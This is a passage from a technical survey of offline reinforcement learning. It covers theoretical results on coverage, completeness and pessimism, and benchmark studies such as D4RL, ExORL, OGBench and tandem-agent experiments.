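The average contains no squares, so there is no double-sampling problem. In the earlier example, where s leads at random to u or v, the squared gap favoured a wrong function that gave all three states the value 0.5. With the unsquared gap, the true function's errors of +0.5 and −0.5 on records from s cancel, so it scores zero for every choice of weights. The wrong function has errors at u and v, so its score is nonzero under any weights that emphasise one of these states over the other. The policy's own weights treat u and v equally, so the wrong function's errors cancel under them, but this is harmless because the function gives the correct return of 0.5 for a trip from s.

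*Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (van der Laan and Kallus, 2026) proves that a realisable density ratio can be enough to evaluate a single policy, without any value function. The method starts from a guess at the ratio and repeatedly updates it with the transitions in the data, fitting a function from the class each time. Fitted Q-iteration has a similar loop but can diverge, because its update shrinks errors by one measure and its fitting step controls them by another. The ratio method uses the same measure for both steps, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how much two probability distributions differ. With unlimited data, the divergence from the true ratio is multiplied by at most γ each round, so with γ = 0.9 less than 0.003% of it remains after 100 rounds.

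The proof also assumes that the policy sometimes visits everything in the data. That assumption fails in the hidden-subset problem, where the data include unplanted states that no policy reaches, so the result doesn't contradict the lower bound for that problem.

If the data don't cover the policy, a variant of the method counts only the rewards before the first uncovered step. This gives a lower bound on the policy's return when rewards can't be negative. For the ring road followed by the ferry, the bound is 3, the same as with pessimism.

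Zhan and colleagues (2022) learn the optimal policy directly instead of evaluating candidate policies. Their method needs one function class that contains the optimal policy's density ratio and another that contains its state values, V*. It also relies on a strong regularisation term, an extra penalty in the objective. The number of records it needs grows as 1/ε⁶ for an accuracy of ε, so halving the error takes 64 times as many records, compared with four times under the bound above. Chen and Jiang (2022) avoid the regularisation by assuming a *value gap*, meaning that in every state the best action beats the second-best by at least a fixed amount Δ.

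| Result | What the classes must contain | What the data must cover | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Jiang (2019) | Q* | every policy | completeness |
| Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) | every policy's Q-function | the comparison policy | completeness |
| Uehara and Sun (2021) | the true dynamics | the comparison policy | none |
| Zhan and colleagues (2022) | V* and the optimal policy's density ratio | the optimal policy | strong regularisation |
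| Chen and Jiang (2022) | Q* and the optimal policy's density ratio | the optimal policy | value gap |
| Golowich and Moitra (2024) | Q*, in a linear class | the optimal policy | completeness |

### Four functions and a hidden partition

The table leaves out the setting of many popular methods, which approximate only Q*, with a neural network rather than a linear class, and use data that cover at best one good policy. In their 2026 paper on partial coverage, Liu and colleagues proved that completeness is not enough in this setting.

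In their construction, an episode starts with a choice between actions u and v. One of them pays 1 with probability 1/2 and leads to a random state in group A. The other pays 1 with the slightly higher probability 1/2 + Δ and leads to a random state in group B. Each group has m states, and there is nothing to decide in them. States in group A lead to exit A and states in group B to exit B, where the last decision is between three actions:

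| Reward | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exit A | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| Exit B | 0 | −2 | 1 |

In half of the possible worlds, x and y swap rewards at both exits. The worlds also differ in whether u or v leads to group B and in how the 2m middle states divide into the two groups.

The optimal policy takes the action that leads to group B and then takes z, for a return of 3/2 + Δ. Going to exit A and taking the better of x and y returns 3/2, which is Δ less. The behaviour policy picks u or v with equal probability and always takes z, so the optimal policy's coverage number is only 2, but no record contains x or y.

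The function class has four members, one for each combination of two options at the start and two at the exits. At the start, either u has the value 3/2 and v has 3/2 + Δ, or the reverse. At the exits, the values are the rewards in the table, with x and y either as shown or swapped. All four functions give every middle state the value 1, because the best action at either exit has reward 1.

The class is complete because the Bellman update maps any of the four functions to a function in the class, with the true rewards at the exits, 1 in the middle, and the true average reward plus 1 at the start. The class also contains Q* in every world.

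A learner can't tell whether x or y loses 2. At exit A, choosing between them at random earns −1/2 on average, while z earns 0. At exit B, z is better still. It is therefore sensible to take z everywhere and try to reach exit B. This returns 3/2 + Δ if the first action was right and 1/2 if it was wrong.

Because the records are separate steps, they contain only two kinds of evidence about which first action leads to exit B. The first is the difference in the first reward, but distinguishing a probability of 1/2 from 1/2 + Δ takes on the order of 1/Δ² records, or about a million if Δ is 0.001. The second, as in the hidden-subset problem, is a middle state that appears in one record as the result of u or v and in another with its exit. Such a repeat is unlikely before about √m records.

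Liu and colleagues put numbers on this. If the data contain n records from each of the three stages, any learner's average shortfall over the possible worlds is at least

½ · ( 1 − 6n²/m − 4Δ√n ),

as long as m is at least 4n². With groups of a trillion states, Δ = 0.0001 and 100,000 records per stage, that is about 0.41, out of an optimal return of 1.5.

Choosing between u and v by coin flip and then taking z returns 1 + Δ/2 on average, the same as the behaviour policy. A learner that can't tell whether u or v is better can't be sure of beating this average, because favouring u helps in some worlds and hurts equally in others.

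To reach a smaller error ε, the learner needs at least on the order of

(1/ε) · min{ √S, 1/Δ² }

records, where S is the number of states. The factor 1/ε comes from a variant in which most episodes skip the problem, so that only a fraction 4ε of the records are of any use. In an ordinary problem, confusing two actions whose values differ by Δ costs only Δ. Here it costs about 1/2 however small Δ is.

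A learner could get the answer from complete trajectories, since each one shows the first action and the exit. Liu and colleagues prevent this as Jia and colleagues did, by copying the middle stage many times with an action that redraws the state. This raises the optimal policy's coverage number only to 4.

### What a set of optimal Q-functions leaves out

The learner can estimate Q* almost perfectly, since all four functions have an average Bellman error of at most Δ along the optimal path, but it still can't choose a policy.

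All four functions put the value of u at about 3/2. That is correct in every world, but only as the return when the learner acts optimally afterwards, which at exit A requires knowing which of x and y is safe. The learner needs the return of "u, then z", which is 3/2 + Δ in some worlds and 1/2 in others, and none of the four functions takes the value 1/2. A candidate for Q* gives the return of its own optimal policy, but in general not the return of any other policy. This is the strongest form of Che's objection, since it applies even when the class is complete and the data cover the optimal policy.

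A richer class doesn't solve the problem. A class containing every policy's Q-function would have to include the values of always taking z, which are 0 in group A and 1 in group B. It would therefore need a separate function for each way of dividing the middle states into the two groups, and even 100 middle states can be divided in about 10²⁹ ways. With groups of a trillion states, the logarithm of the class size in the pessimism bound exceeds a trillion. A class of models or density ratios would also need a separate member for each division.

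Missing information about other policies also affects how one should be pessimistic. When learners have a set of candidates for Q*, Liu and colleagues report, they commonly pick the candidate with the lowest starting value and follow its best actions. Suppose there is one state, and the data leave two candidates:

| | Action x | Action y |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Candidate 2 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

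Candidate 2 has the lower best value, 0.51 compared with 1 for candidate 1, so the common method follows candidate 2 and takes y. If candidate 1 is correct, y earns 0 instead of 1. A learner that scores each action by its lowest value across the candidates picks x instead and loses at most 0.02. The candidates give these scores directly when there is only one decision. Over several steps they don't, because the learner then has to score policies whose values none of the candidates gives.

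### Conditions that make Q* enough

Liu and colleagues recover the safer kind of pessimism by considering every environment whose Q* is among the remaining candidates. Every policy has a well-defined return in each of these environments. The learner chooses a probability distribution over policies to minimize its worst shortfall across them. An environment counts for less if the remaining candidates have large Bellman errors along its optimal policy. If that environment were real and the data covered its optimal policy, the data would already have eliminated those candidates.

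They bound the learner's shortfall by the sum of the error in estimating the true optimal policy and a *decision complexity*, which measures how much the best possible choice can still lose because of the remaining ambiguity. In the hidden-partition problem, the estimation error is tiny but the decision complexity is large. Each term can be bounded if one of three conditions holds.

For the decision complexity, the conditions are:

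- *A value gap.* The shortfall is then at most about H/Δ times the square root of the estimation error, where H is the number of steps. With ten steps and a gap of 0.1, the multiplier is 100. The method by Chen and Jiang needed to know the gap or to collect new data for a guarantee of this kind, and the new method needs neither.
- *Curvature.* With continuous actions such as steering angles there is no gap, because neighbouring actions have nearly the same value. It is enough that the value falls off at least as fast as some power of the distance from the best action.
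- *Regularisation.* The objective includes a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which makes the best policy unique and keeps it from jumping when the values change slightly.

The estimation error is small if the class is complete, or if a second class contains the optimal policy's density ratio. The third possibility is *low Bellman rank*, which means that the average Bellman error of any function under any policy is the inner product of two short vectors, one for the policy and one for the function. This works only with unusual data, collected by repeatedly picking a policy at random and drawing two independent records from it. The product of the two records' gaps then averages to a squared error without the noise. The policies that generated the data must also cover the optimal policy's vector. Liu and colleagues show that if either requirement is missing, learning can again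 take impractically many records.

Any condition for the first term works with any condition for the second, which makes nine combinations, seven of them new. One combines regularisation with completeness, as in Conservative Q-Learning, a popular method that lowers the values of actions that are rare in the data. Liu and colleagues give the first guarantee for this combination with general function classes. The number of records required grows as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε⁴ in earlier work on the regularised setting by Uehara and colleagues (2023). The two rates aren't directly comparable, though, because the faster one is for the return after the penalty and the slower one is for the return without it.

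The constants are also large. With ten steps and a penalty weight of 1 on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the multiplier on the square root of the estimation error is about 123,000, compared with 100 for the value gap above. The algorithm's minimisation and maximisation are both hard to compute exactly, and no one has yet proved that learning is impossible whenever the decision complexity is large.

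These guarantees all concern matching the optimal policy, so the data must cover it. When they don't, a learner with only candidates for Q* may be unable to match the best covered policy. To show this, Liu and colleagues alter the hidden-partition problem so that u always gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and v with probability 0.5. The value gap is now 0.1 or more in every state. The policy that reaches exit B and takes z has good coverage in every world and returns 1.5 or 1.6. But the first reward no longer indicates which action leads to B, and a learner that guesses wrong and takes z falls about 1 short of that return.

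### The distance to deep-learning practice

Choosing the policy with the highest pessimistic score means searching over all policies and all functions, which is intractable with neural networks. Xie, Cheng and colleagues also proposed a version that proceeds in rounds. In each round, the learner finds the most pessimistic value function f for its current policy, multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η·f(s,a)), where η is a small step size, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. After the last round, it acts in each episode with a policy drawn at random from all the rounds. The updates must be gradual because the pessimistic function changes with the policy, so a learner that switched to the highest-rated action each round could keep changing its policy without ever settling.

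This takes many rounds. With four actions, γ = 0.9 and returns of up to 10, the part of the error bound that comes from the updates is still about 0.8 after 10,000 rounds. The learner also must store every round's value function because the final policies depend on all of them.

Jiang and Xie describe several points where practical versions depart from the theory. Finding the most pessimistic function is a minimisation with a maximisation inside it, which is hard to tune with neural networks, so implementations use ordinary bootstrapped updates instead. In a problem with a fixed number of steps, these updates settle the later values before the earlier ones, so pessimism about the start of an episode has little influence on the later values. Other methods subtract an uncertainty estimate from each value as they compute it. A formula gives this uncertainty for linear functions, and a common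 heuristic for neural networks applies it to the last layer, where the proof no longer holds.

Many practical methods penalise the learned policy for choosing actions that the behaviour policy rarely chose, usually through the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two policies give an action. This can keep each choice close to the data without keeping the whole trajectory close to it. A ratio of 1.5 at every step adds only 0.4 per step to the penalty, but over 20 steps the ratios multiply to more than 3,000.

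The method above computes its policy directly from the stored value functions, whereas robots, for example, usually have separate networks for the values and the policy. Its original guarantee also weakened as the number of actions grew, so it didn't cover continuous actions. *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent* (Li, Zhang and Jiang, 2026) removes this second restriction by replacing the number of actions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the comparison policy and the starting policy, which can be moderate even when there are infinitely many actions.

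The separate network is harder to deal with because its parameters affect all states at once, a difficulty that Li and colleagues call *contextual coupling*. Suppose there is a single decision in one of two situations, X or Y, and the network can only set one probability p of taking action 1 for both. Compared with the alternative, action 1 gains 1 in X and loses 2 in Y. The data contain X and Y equally often, but X actually comes up 90% of the time in one possible world and 10% in another. The best p is 1 in the first world, where action 1 gains 0.7 on average, and 0 in the second, where it loses 1.7. An update that uses only averages over the data gives the same p in both worlds, so its average reward is at least about 0.5 below the best possible in one of them. A policy that could treat X and Y separately would take action 1 only in X, whatever their frequencies.

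Li and colleagues prove that, for any update that relies only on the recorded distribution of states, there are problems where the average shortfall never shrinks, even with infinite data, exact value functions and good coverage of the comparison policy. The proof doesn't apply to updates that reweight the data towards the states the current policy visits, but the weights either vary enormously or require all-policy coverage, a requirement that pessimism was meant to remove.

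Their positive results assume that the policy network and the value function are suitably compatible. Under this assumption they give two practical updates, one based on least-squares regression and the other on guarding against the worst plausible reweighting of the recorded states. When the data come from the comparison policy itself, the second update is closely related to behaviour cloning, which trains the network to imitate the recorded actions.

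## Benchmark experiments that vary the dataset

In simulation, researchers can keep the task fixed and change only the data. They can then run the learned policy in the simulator and measure its return directly, which a hospital can't do.

### Grades of data and what a score means

The most widely used collection of datasets is D4RL. Fu (2020), in *D4RL*, wanted data closer to real uses than the records of partly trained agents that earlier benchmarks offered, and added data from hand-designed controllers, human demonstrators and mixtures of policies. The best-known part still has simulated robots that earn rewards for moving forward: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged walker and a "half-cheetah". Their datasets come in grades:

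- *random*, from an untrained policy;
- *medium*, from a policy whose training stopped partway;
- *medium-replay*, everything the learner recorded on the way to the medium policy;
- *medium-expert*, medium and expert data in equal parts;
- *expert*, from a fully trained policy.

A D4RL score is

100 × (J(π) − J(random policy)) / (J(expert policy) − J(random policy)).

The normalised score is 0 for the random policy and 100 for the expert. If the random policy returns 200 and the expert 3,200, a policy that returns 1,700 scores 50. Scores above 100 are possible because the expert may not be optimal. The score doesn't compare the learner with its dataset, so researchers usually add a policy trained by behaviour cloning. A perfect clone would earn the behaviour policy's average return.

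*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) introduced a newer benchmark with 85 datasets from eight types of environment. The datasets contain no rewards, and the agent has to reach a goal state given at test time. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) uses a version with ordinary rewards. This version has five goals per environment and relabels the same transitions with rewards for each goal. The standard set has 10 environments, for a total of 50 tasks.

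### One step and several steps on D4RL

Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared one-step improvement with two methods that repeat the step, all with the same penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour. The several-step method trained the Q-function and the policy to convergence in every round, while the iterative method alternated single small updates of each, as most earlier methods did. The table averages each method's scores over the three robots.

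| Dataset | Cloning | One step | Several steps | Iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 7 | 11 | 10 |
| Medium-replay | 27 | 62 | not run | not run |
| Medium | 54 | 75 | 57 | 59 |
| Medium-expert | 67 | 102 | 90 | 95 |

The one-step learner beat the clone on all twelve datasets behind these averages. If the clone performs about as well as the behaviour policy, this is a clear improvement on the average return. The comparison with the best recorded trajectories is less favourable. Half of the medium-expert data comes from a policy that scores about 100, so a score of 102 roughly matches the better half of the data. A learner could reach that score by finding and imitating the good trajectories, without stitching.

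Iterative methods outperformed one-step methods only on the random data. On the random half-cheetah data, the best iterative method in the original benchmark scored 35, compared with 7 for one step. Brandfonbrener and colleagues then mixed trajectories from the random and medium half-cheetah datasets in varying proportions to find where one step became better, and it did so with a surprisingly small share of medium data.

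The researchers also checked why iterative training does harm. As training went on, the learner's Q-function increasingly overestimated the returns of its own policies. When they trained fresh Q-functions for the same policies on separate data, the systematic overestimation disappeared, although the squared error still grew as the policies moved away from the data. This suggests that the learner had repeatedly chosen actions whose values it overestimated because of chance features of its one dataset, and then spread these errors through bootstrapping.

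These scores are somewhat inflated for all the methods. Brandfonbrener and colleagues tried six penalty settings for each method and used the simulator to choose among them, as is common on D4RL. Someone with only a fixed dataset would have to choose without running the policies.

More recently, Choi and colleagues varied T, which sets how strongly the learner favours high estimated values over recorded actions, on nine D4RL locomotion datasets. The standard method, TD3+BC, did best at T = 1.5. Its average score was 67 for T up to 1.5, 42 for T from 1.5 to 10, and 19 for T from 10 to 40. Splitting the same T into four smaller stages raised these averages to 69, 80 and 41. The staged version therefore tolerated high values of T much better, but it was hardly better in the range where the standard method worked well.

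The stages may help because the first policy, which supplies the actions for bootstrapping, stays closer to the recorded actions when the stages are small. The final policy can then move further from the data without affecting the value estimates. Keeping each policy close to the previous one may not be the reason, since a control that kept all later policies close to the first did slightly better on average, by 0.7 points.

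According to *D5RL* (2024), performance on the most widely used datasets is saturating, so a few more points on them are weak evidence of whether learners can beat harder datasets.

### Expert data and noisy data

Imitation should be hard to beat when the data come from an expert. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, worked out when offline learning has the advantage, for tasks where no trajectory returns more than 1. Let C be the optimal policy's coverage number, S the number of states, H the effective number of steps, 1/(1 − γ), and N the number of records. Up to constants and logarithms, cloning falls short of the optimum by at most

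(C − 1)·H/2 + S·H/N,

and a pessimistic learner by at most

√(C·S·H/N) + C·S·H/N.

The first term in cloning's limit doesn't shrink with more data, because cloning also copies the behaviour policy's mistakes. With S = 50, H = 100, N = 1,000,000 records and C = 1.01, the limits are about 0.5 for cloning and 0.08 for the pessimistic learner. If the data is exactly optimal, C is 1 and cloning's limit falls to 0.005. Kumar and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on S·H/N in the worst case, so cloning's limit with optimal data is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors.

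One experiment used a simulated robot arm that has to open a drawer and grasp the object inside. In two of the three tasks, something blocks the drawer. A nearly expert script produced 5,000 trajectories for each task, and the researchers kept only the successful ones. A noisy version of the script produced another 5,000, including failures. The offline learner was Conservative Q-Learning (CQL), a pessimistic method.

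| Success rate | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the way | 33% | 52% | 92% |
| Another drawer in the way | 17% | 50% | 90% |
| An object in the way | 15% | 24% | 86% |

CQL trained on noisy data did far better than a clone of the expert. It also beat the policy that produced its data. That policy opened and closed drawers successfully in only 40% to 50% of attempts, so it can't have completed the task more often than that. CQL can't have beaten the best recorded trajectory, because a trajectory in these tasks either succeeds or fails, and some of the recorded ones succeeded.

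In the expert-data columns, the clone succeeded at most a third of the time even though every trajectory in the dataset succeeded, presumably because small errors took it to positions from which the data contain no examples of recovery. CQL did much better than the clone but still far worse than its data. When a task is hard to imitate, beating a clone therefore does not show that a method beats the behaviour policy. Noisy data help because they include what happens after a mistake.

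CQL's advantage over cloning on expert data also depended on tuning. With default settings, CQL did worse than cloning on nine of eleven expert datasets, which included drawers, mazes and a robot hand. Kumar and colleagues then adjusted it using only signals from training, such as whether the estimated values kept falling, and it did better than cloning on eight. This is a fairer test of what an offline learner can do, because the adjustments didn't require running the policy.

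Kumar and colleagues trained CQL on seven Atari games, using noisy data that was half expert play and half early, exploratory play. CQL beat behavioral cloning on the same amount of pure expert data in five games. It also beat one-step improvement on the noisy data in five, even though the researchers had tuned the one-step method by running it in the games. On most D4RL datasets, the one-step comparison came out the opposite way. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the many opportunities for stitching in the Atari games, which last up to 27,000 steps.

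### Good policies from wrong rewards

An offline learner can beat the behaviour policy even when trained on wrong rewards, so beating it does not show that the learner used the rewards to find better actions. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained a pessimistic learner on the hopper data after setting every reward to zero, drawing each reward at random, or reversing its sign. The resulting policies often did much better than both the behaviour policy and its clone, and in some cases even beat policies trained on the true rewards. They found similar effects with five algorithms, including CQL and the Decision Transformer, on dozens of datasets.

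Their explanation combines pessimism with the way people collect data. A recording usually ends when the robot falls, and a pessimistic learner assumes the worst about anything the data leave out. Suppose an episode has 10 steps with rewards between −1 and 1, and the learner counts every missing step as −1. The robot can move in a way that makes it fall after 3 steps or in a way that keeps it upright for all 10. If the recorded rewards are all zero, falling is worth −7 and staying upright is worth 0. If the true reward is 0.5 per step but is recorded with its sign reversed, falling is worth −1.5 − 7 = −8.5 and staying upright is worth −5. The learner prefers to stay upright in both cases.

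Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximises whatever rewards it receives while keeping its trajectories within the data. They call this tendency to stay within the data a "survival instinct". It yields a good policy when nearly every policy that stays within the data is good, a condition they call positive data bias. If the data are biased against the behaviour the user wants, even the right rewards may not produce it.

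The learned policy in these experiments has a higher return than the behaviour policy, so it still beats the data by that measure, but this doesn't show that the learner worked out the better actions from the rewards. D4RL scores combine gains learned from the rewards with gains that have other causes. Li and colleagues recommend also training each algorithm on wrong rewards to see how much of the score remains.

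### Data collected without a task

Another way to separate the two effects is to train on the same trajectories with several different rewards. If the learner stands still for one reward and runs for another, the bias in the data can't explain both. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, built a benchmark called ExORL in this way, in three phases:

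1. An exploration method runs in a simulated environment without any reward and records a million transitions. Eight of the nine methods seek out novelty or variety in some form, and the ninth takes random actions.
2. The researchers calculate the reward of every transition for a chosen task.
3. A learner trains on the labelled records without collecting anything more.

The experiments compared five learners: behaviour cloning, three methods designed for offline data, and TD3, a standard online method with no mechanism designed to keep it close to the recorded actions. TD3 usually performed best. From a single dataset for a two-legged walker, it nearly solved standing and walking and made good progress on running. The policies that collected the data were not trained for any of these tasks.

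TD3 probably succeeds here because the data contain a wide range of actions, including bad ones, which correct its mistaken value estimates. This is close to all-policy coverage, where a learner needs no pessimism. In the D4RL datasets, by contrast, the actions come mostly from one or a few policies, so an unconstrained learner can choose actions outside the data whose values it overestimates.

Yarats and colleagues compared two datasets for the walker: the complete record of a TD3 agent that had learned to stand, and data from reward-free exploration. Averaged over standing, walking, running and flipping, TD3 trained on the exploratory data scored 106% higher than TD3 trained on the standing agent's data. For transfer to a new task, a mixture of 25% exploratory and 75% task-directed data did nearly as well as exploratory data alone. On the task that the directed data came from, adding a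 fairly small share of exploratory data let TD3 match the best offline method.

Exploration did not help on every task. In a reaching task with a robot arm, random actions produced better data than any of the exploration methods, whose data came from positions outside the arm's workspace. On the half-cheetah running task, the learned policies remained well below the optimum, probably because the data contained too little fast running. Performance rose as the datasets grew from 100,000 to 10 million transitions, but on the walker running task it began to level off below the optimum.

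The ranking of the learners may also partly reflect how the offline methods were tuned. Yarats and colleagues tuned them on data from an agent trained to run, where staying close to recorded actions helps, and then used them on exploratory data. With a weaker penalty for departing from recorded actions, those methods should behave more like TD3. The effect of the data on TD3 doesn't depend on this tuning.

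### Whether the values or the policy fall short

An offline learner can fail because its value estimates are wrong, because its policy uses them poorly, or because the policy reaches unfamiliar states. *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) separates the first two causes by training the value function and the policy on different amounts of data. If performance improves with more data for the policy but barely improves with more data for the value function, the policy is the limiting part. The experiments covered eight environments, several ways of learning values and three ways of turning values into a policy, for a total of 15,488 training runs.

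The method for turning values into a policy often mattered more than the method for learning the values. One popular method imitates the recorded actions, weighting each one exponentially by its estimated advantage. A record with weight e¹⁰ then counts as much as about 3,000 records with weight e², so the policy effectively learns from few examples. The policy is also limited to averages of recorded actions. Another method moves the policy's action in the direction that raises the Q-value, with a penalty for departing from the data. It did as well or better in 15 of 16 comparisons. On ExORL data for the walker, it scored 191 and weighted imitation scored 99, using value functions trained in the same way.

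In a large maze where a four-legged robot earns a reward only at the goal, the value estimates limited performance. All three kinds of policy scored 0 with the behaviour policy's Q-function, which one-step improvement uses. They scored between 12 and 24 with implicit Q-learning, which approximates the value of the best recorded action at each step. The behaviour policy seldom reaches the goal from distant parts of such a maze, so its Q-function hardly distinguishes between actions there. The "stop" and "go" example had the same problem on a small scale.

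To test the third possibility, Park and colleagues compared the learned actions with those of a strong reference policy on the training states, on held-out states from the same dataset, and on the states the learned policy visited. When the agents continued training with new experience, in many environments only the difference on visited states shrank, and that difference was also the best predictor of performance. This suggests that the learners were often already about as good as the data allowed on familiar states, and that most of their lost return came from states unlike those in the data.

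Broad coverage can be more valuable than high-quality individual trajectories. Park and colleagues added noise to an expert policy while it collected data. The noise made its actions worse but took it to more states, and policies trained on the data generally performed better. This fits Kumar and colleagues' results with a noisy scripted policy. Li and colleagues warn, however, that broader data also make a learner more sensitive to wrong rewards, because it can choose from more kinds of behaviour while staying within the data.

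### The structure of pessimism

Many researchers suspect that too much pessimism stops a policy from generalising to unfamiliar states. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the structure of the pessimism matters more than its amount. They test this on a simulated two-jointed arm whose shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle and whose hand has to reach the centre. Rotating the arm around the circle doesn't change the problem, so the best action doesn't depend on where the shoulder is.

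In a first experiment, networks were trained to reproduce values that had been deliberately set too low, for four shoulder positions spaced 90 degrees apart. The error was the same at all four positions in one version and differed between them in the other. The networks were then tested at new positions. Pessimism is measured as the largest gap between the true value and the lowered one, and the best possible return is about 1.

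| Amount of pessimism | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return at new positions, same error everywhere | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Return at new positions, error differs by position | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

Pessimism ten times the best possible return did no harm when the error was the same everywhere, but when the errors differed, more pessimism made performance worse. (In the last column the network also did badly at the training positions, with a return of 0.51, so poor generalisation doesn't explain the whole drop.) Weltevrede and colleagues prove that an infinitely wide network can generalise perfectly under symmetric pessimism of any size, if the best action's lowered value stays far enough above the others, but can be certain to fail under much milder asymmetric pessimism.

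In offline learning, the dataset determines where the pessimism applies, and a real dataset is rarely symmetric. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a policy with implicit Q-learning on data from a single shoulder position. With a mixed dataset, the policy achieved a return of 0.34 across the test positions. Adding copies of the observations rotated by multiples of 90 degrees raised this to 0.68. A penalty that made the network give the same output for an observation and its rotated copy raised it to 0.96.

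The dataset had no records at the other shoulder positions, so C_π is infinite for any policy that acts there. The learner does well because the researchers know how those positions relate to the recorded one and build this into its training. The linear dose example worked for the same reason. The evidence comes from one small environment and two algorithms, and the method may be limited to problems whose symmetries are known in advance.

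### A billion records and long tasks

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a very large and varied dataset is enough on four of the hardest OGBench tasks. In one, a robot arm must move eight cubes. In two others, it must press buttons to solve a puzzle, and in the fourth, a humanoid robot must walk through a giant maze. Scripts that moved cubes, pressed buttons or walked around at random generated up to a billion transitions per environment, about a thousand times as many as usual. The researchers removed goals that required states outside the data, and checked that learners trained on data from the same scripts could solve versions with fewer objects.

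One study tested a form of behaviour cloning and three standard offline methods on four tasks. None of the methods solved all four tasks, even with a billion transitions, and every method failed completely on the task with eight cubes. Success rates often stopped rising well below 100%. Networks up to 35 times as large helped on some tasks but didn't solve the problem, and neither did changes to the learning rate, architecture or regularisation.

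Park and colleagues suspected that the length of the tasks was causing failures, and used a combination lock to isolate its effect. Random data almost never reached the last stages of the lock described earlier, but their data covered every stage evenly, so missing records couldn't explain a failure. A standard method that bootstraps from the next state still did worse as the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 stages. Its value estimates looked nearly consistent from one step to the next but were far from the true values, and the errors grew with distance from the end.

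A variant added up 64 recorded rewards before bootstrapping, so in a lock with 4,096 stages, information from the end passes through 64 estimates instead of 4,096. This variant had much smaller errors and still worked on longer locks. The theoretical lower bounds involve a similar growth of errors over many steps, but in this experiment the errors grew even with a moderately sized network and complete coverage.

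The same remedy helped on the four robot tasks. Looking further ahead before bootstrapping improved results on several of them, and splitting the policy into one part that picks subgoals and another that reaches them improved results on others. A method called SHARSA does both. It trains a network to generate states like those the recorded trajectories reach some steps later, samples several as candidate subgoals, and picks the one with the highest value under the behaviour policy. This is one-step improvement applied to subgoals instead of single actions. Only SHARSA and a close variant achieved more than trivial success on all four tasks.

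The earlier failures therefore can't have been caused by a limit on what anyone could learn from those billion records. On any benchmark, a low score reflects only the algorithms and settings the researchers tried, whereas a lower bound applies to every algorithm. High scores don't contradict the lower bounds, because the bounds are for the worst environment and a benchmark includes only the environments its designers chose. Kumar and colleagues add that Zanette's exponential bound for batch learning applies to evaluating policies that go outside the data. A learner that keeps to recorded actions avoids those policies, and in Zanette's example it could still beat a clone by stitching.

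None of the methods that Park and colleagues tried mastered all four tasks, and performance sometimes fell as the dataset grew. Adding up recorded rewards over many steps relies on the assumption that the recorded actions are nearly optimal over short stretches. A variant of SHARSA relaxes this assumption by choosing among several candidate actions as well as subgoals.

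## Experiments that compare fixed data with fresh interaction

An offline learner's benchmark score doesn't measure how much better the same learner would have done by gathering its own data. Running it online doesn't settle this, because it would then also train on different data. *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) avoids this problem by training two learners on identical data that only one of them can influence.

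### Two learners on one stream of data

The idea comes from a 1963 psychology experiment in which Held and Hein coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled the movement. Only the animal in control developed adequate vision.

In the *tandem* version, an active agent learns to play an Atari game for 200 million steps. It uses Double-DQN, a standard method that trains a network to estimate Q* and takes the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves. A passive agent with the same architecture but different starting weights trains on the same batches of records in the same order. The active agent supplies the data, so a passive agent that scores lower has done worse than its behaviour policy.

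Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately. Pong was an exception, perhaps because it has only three actions and few irreversible mistakes. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the recorded states, on average. Their networks gave similar values to the actions the active agent usually took, but their values for the other actions differed more. If an agent has 18 actions and moves at random 1% of the time, each action it doesn't prefer makes up only about 1 in 1,800 of its records.

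Bootstrapping was a likely cause of the performance gap, so Ostrovski and colleagues trained the passive network on the same sequence of targets that the active network computed for itself. The passive network stopped overestimating, but the gap shrank only a little.

Changing the data had more effect. When the active agent made more random moves, the passive agent's performance came closer to the active agent's. Making the game less predictable by sometimes repeating the previous action instead of the chosen one adds no new actions to the records, and it had no substantial effect. Letting the passive agent draw on a longer history helped somewhat, but mostly delayed its failure.

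In a harsher variant, Ostrovski and colleagues trained one agent for part of the run and then copied it. The original stopped learning but kept playing, and the copy trained on the data from that play. Although the copy started with a good policy and data from that same policy, its play quickly got worse in all but the easiest games.

The copy failed in the same way when it learned only by ordinary regression on the recorded returns, without bootstrapping. Its errors on the recorded behaviour became small, but a policy that chose the actions with the highest estimates still collapsed. This method is one-step improvement without a penalty for deviating from the recorded behaviour. The guarantee for one-step improvement assumes exact values, but the network's values for rare actions were wrong.

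The network also affects the gap between the passive and active agents. Giving the passive agent more updates on the same data made it worse, so it was not undertrained. When it shared all but the last layer with the active agent and trained only that last, linear layer, it did as well as the active agent. The paper is inconsistent about network size, since its main text associates wider networks with a smaller gap and deeper ones with a larger gap, while its appendix states the reverse.

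Finally, the researchers let the passive agent play too and mixed its own data into its training batches. The gap shrank substantially when this data made up 10% to 20% of each batch, and disappeared at 50%.

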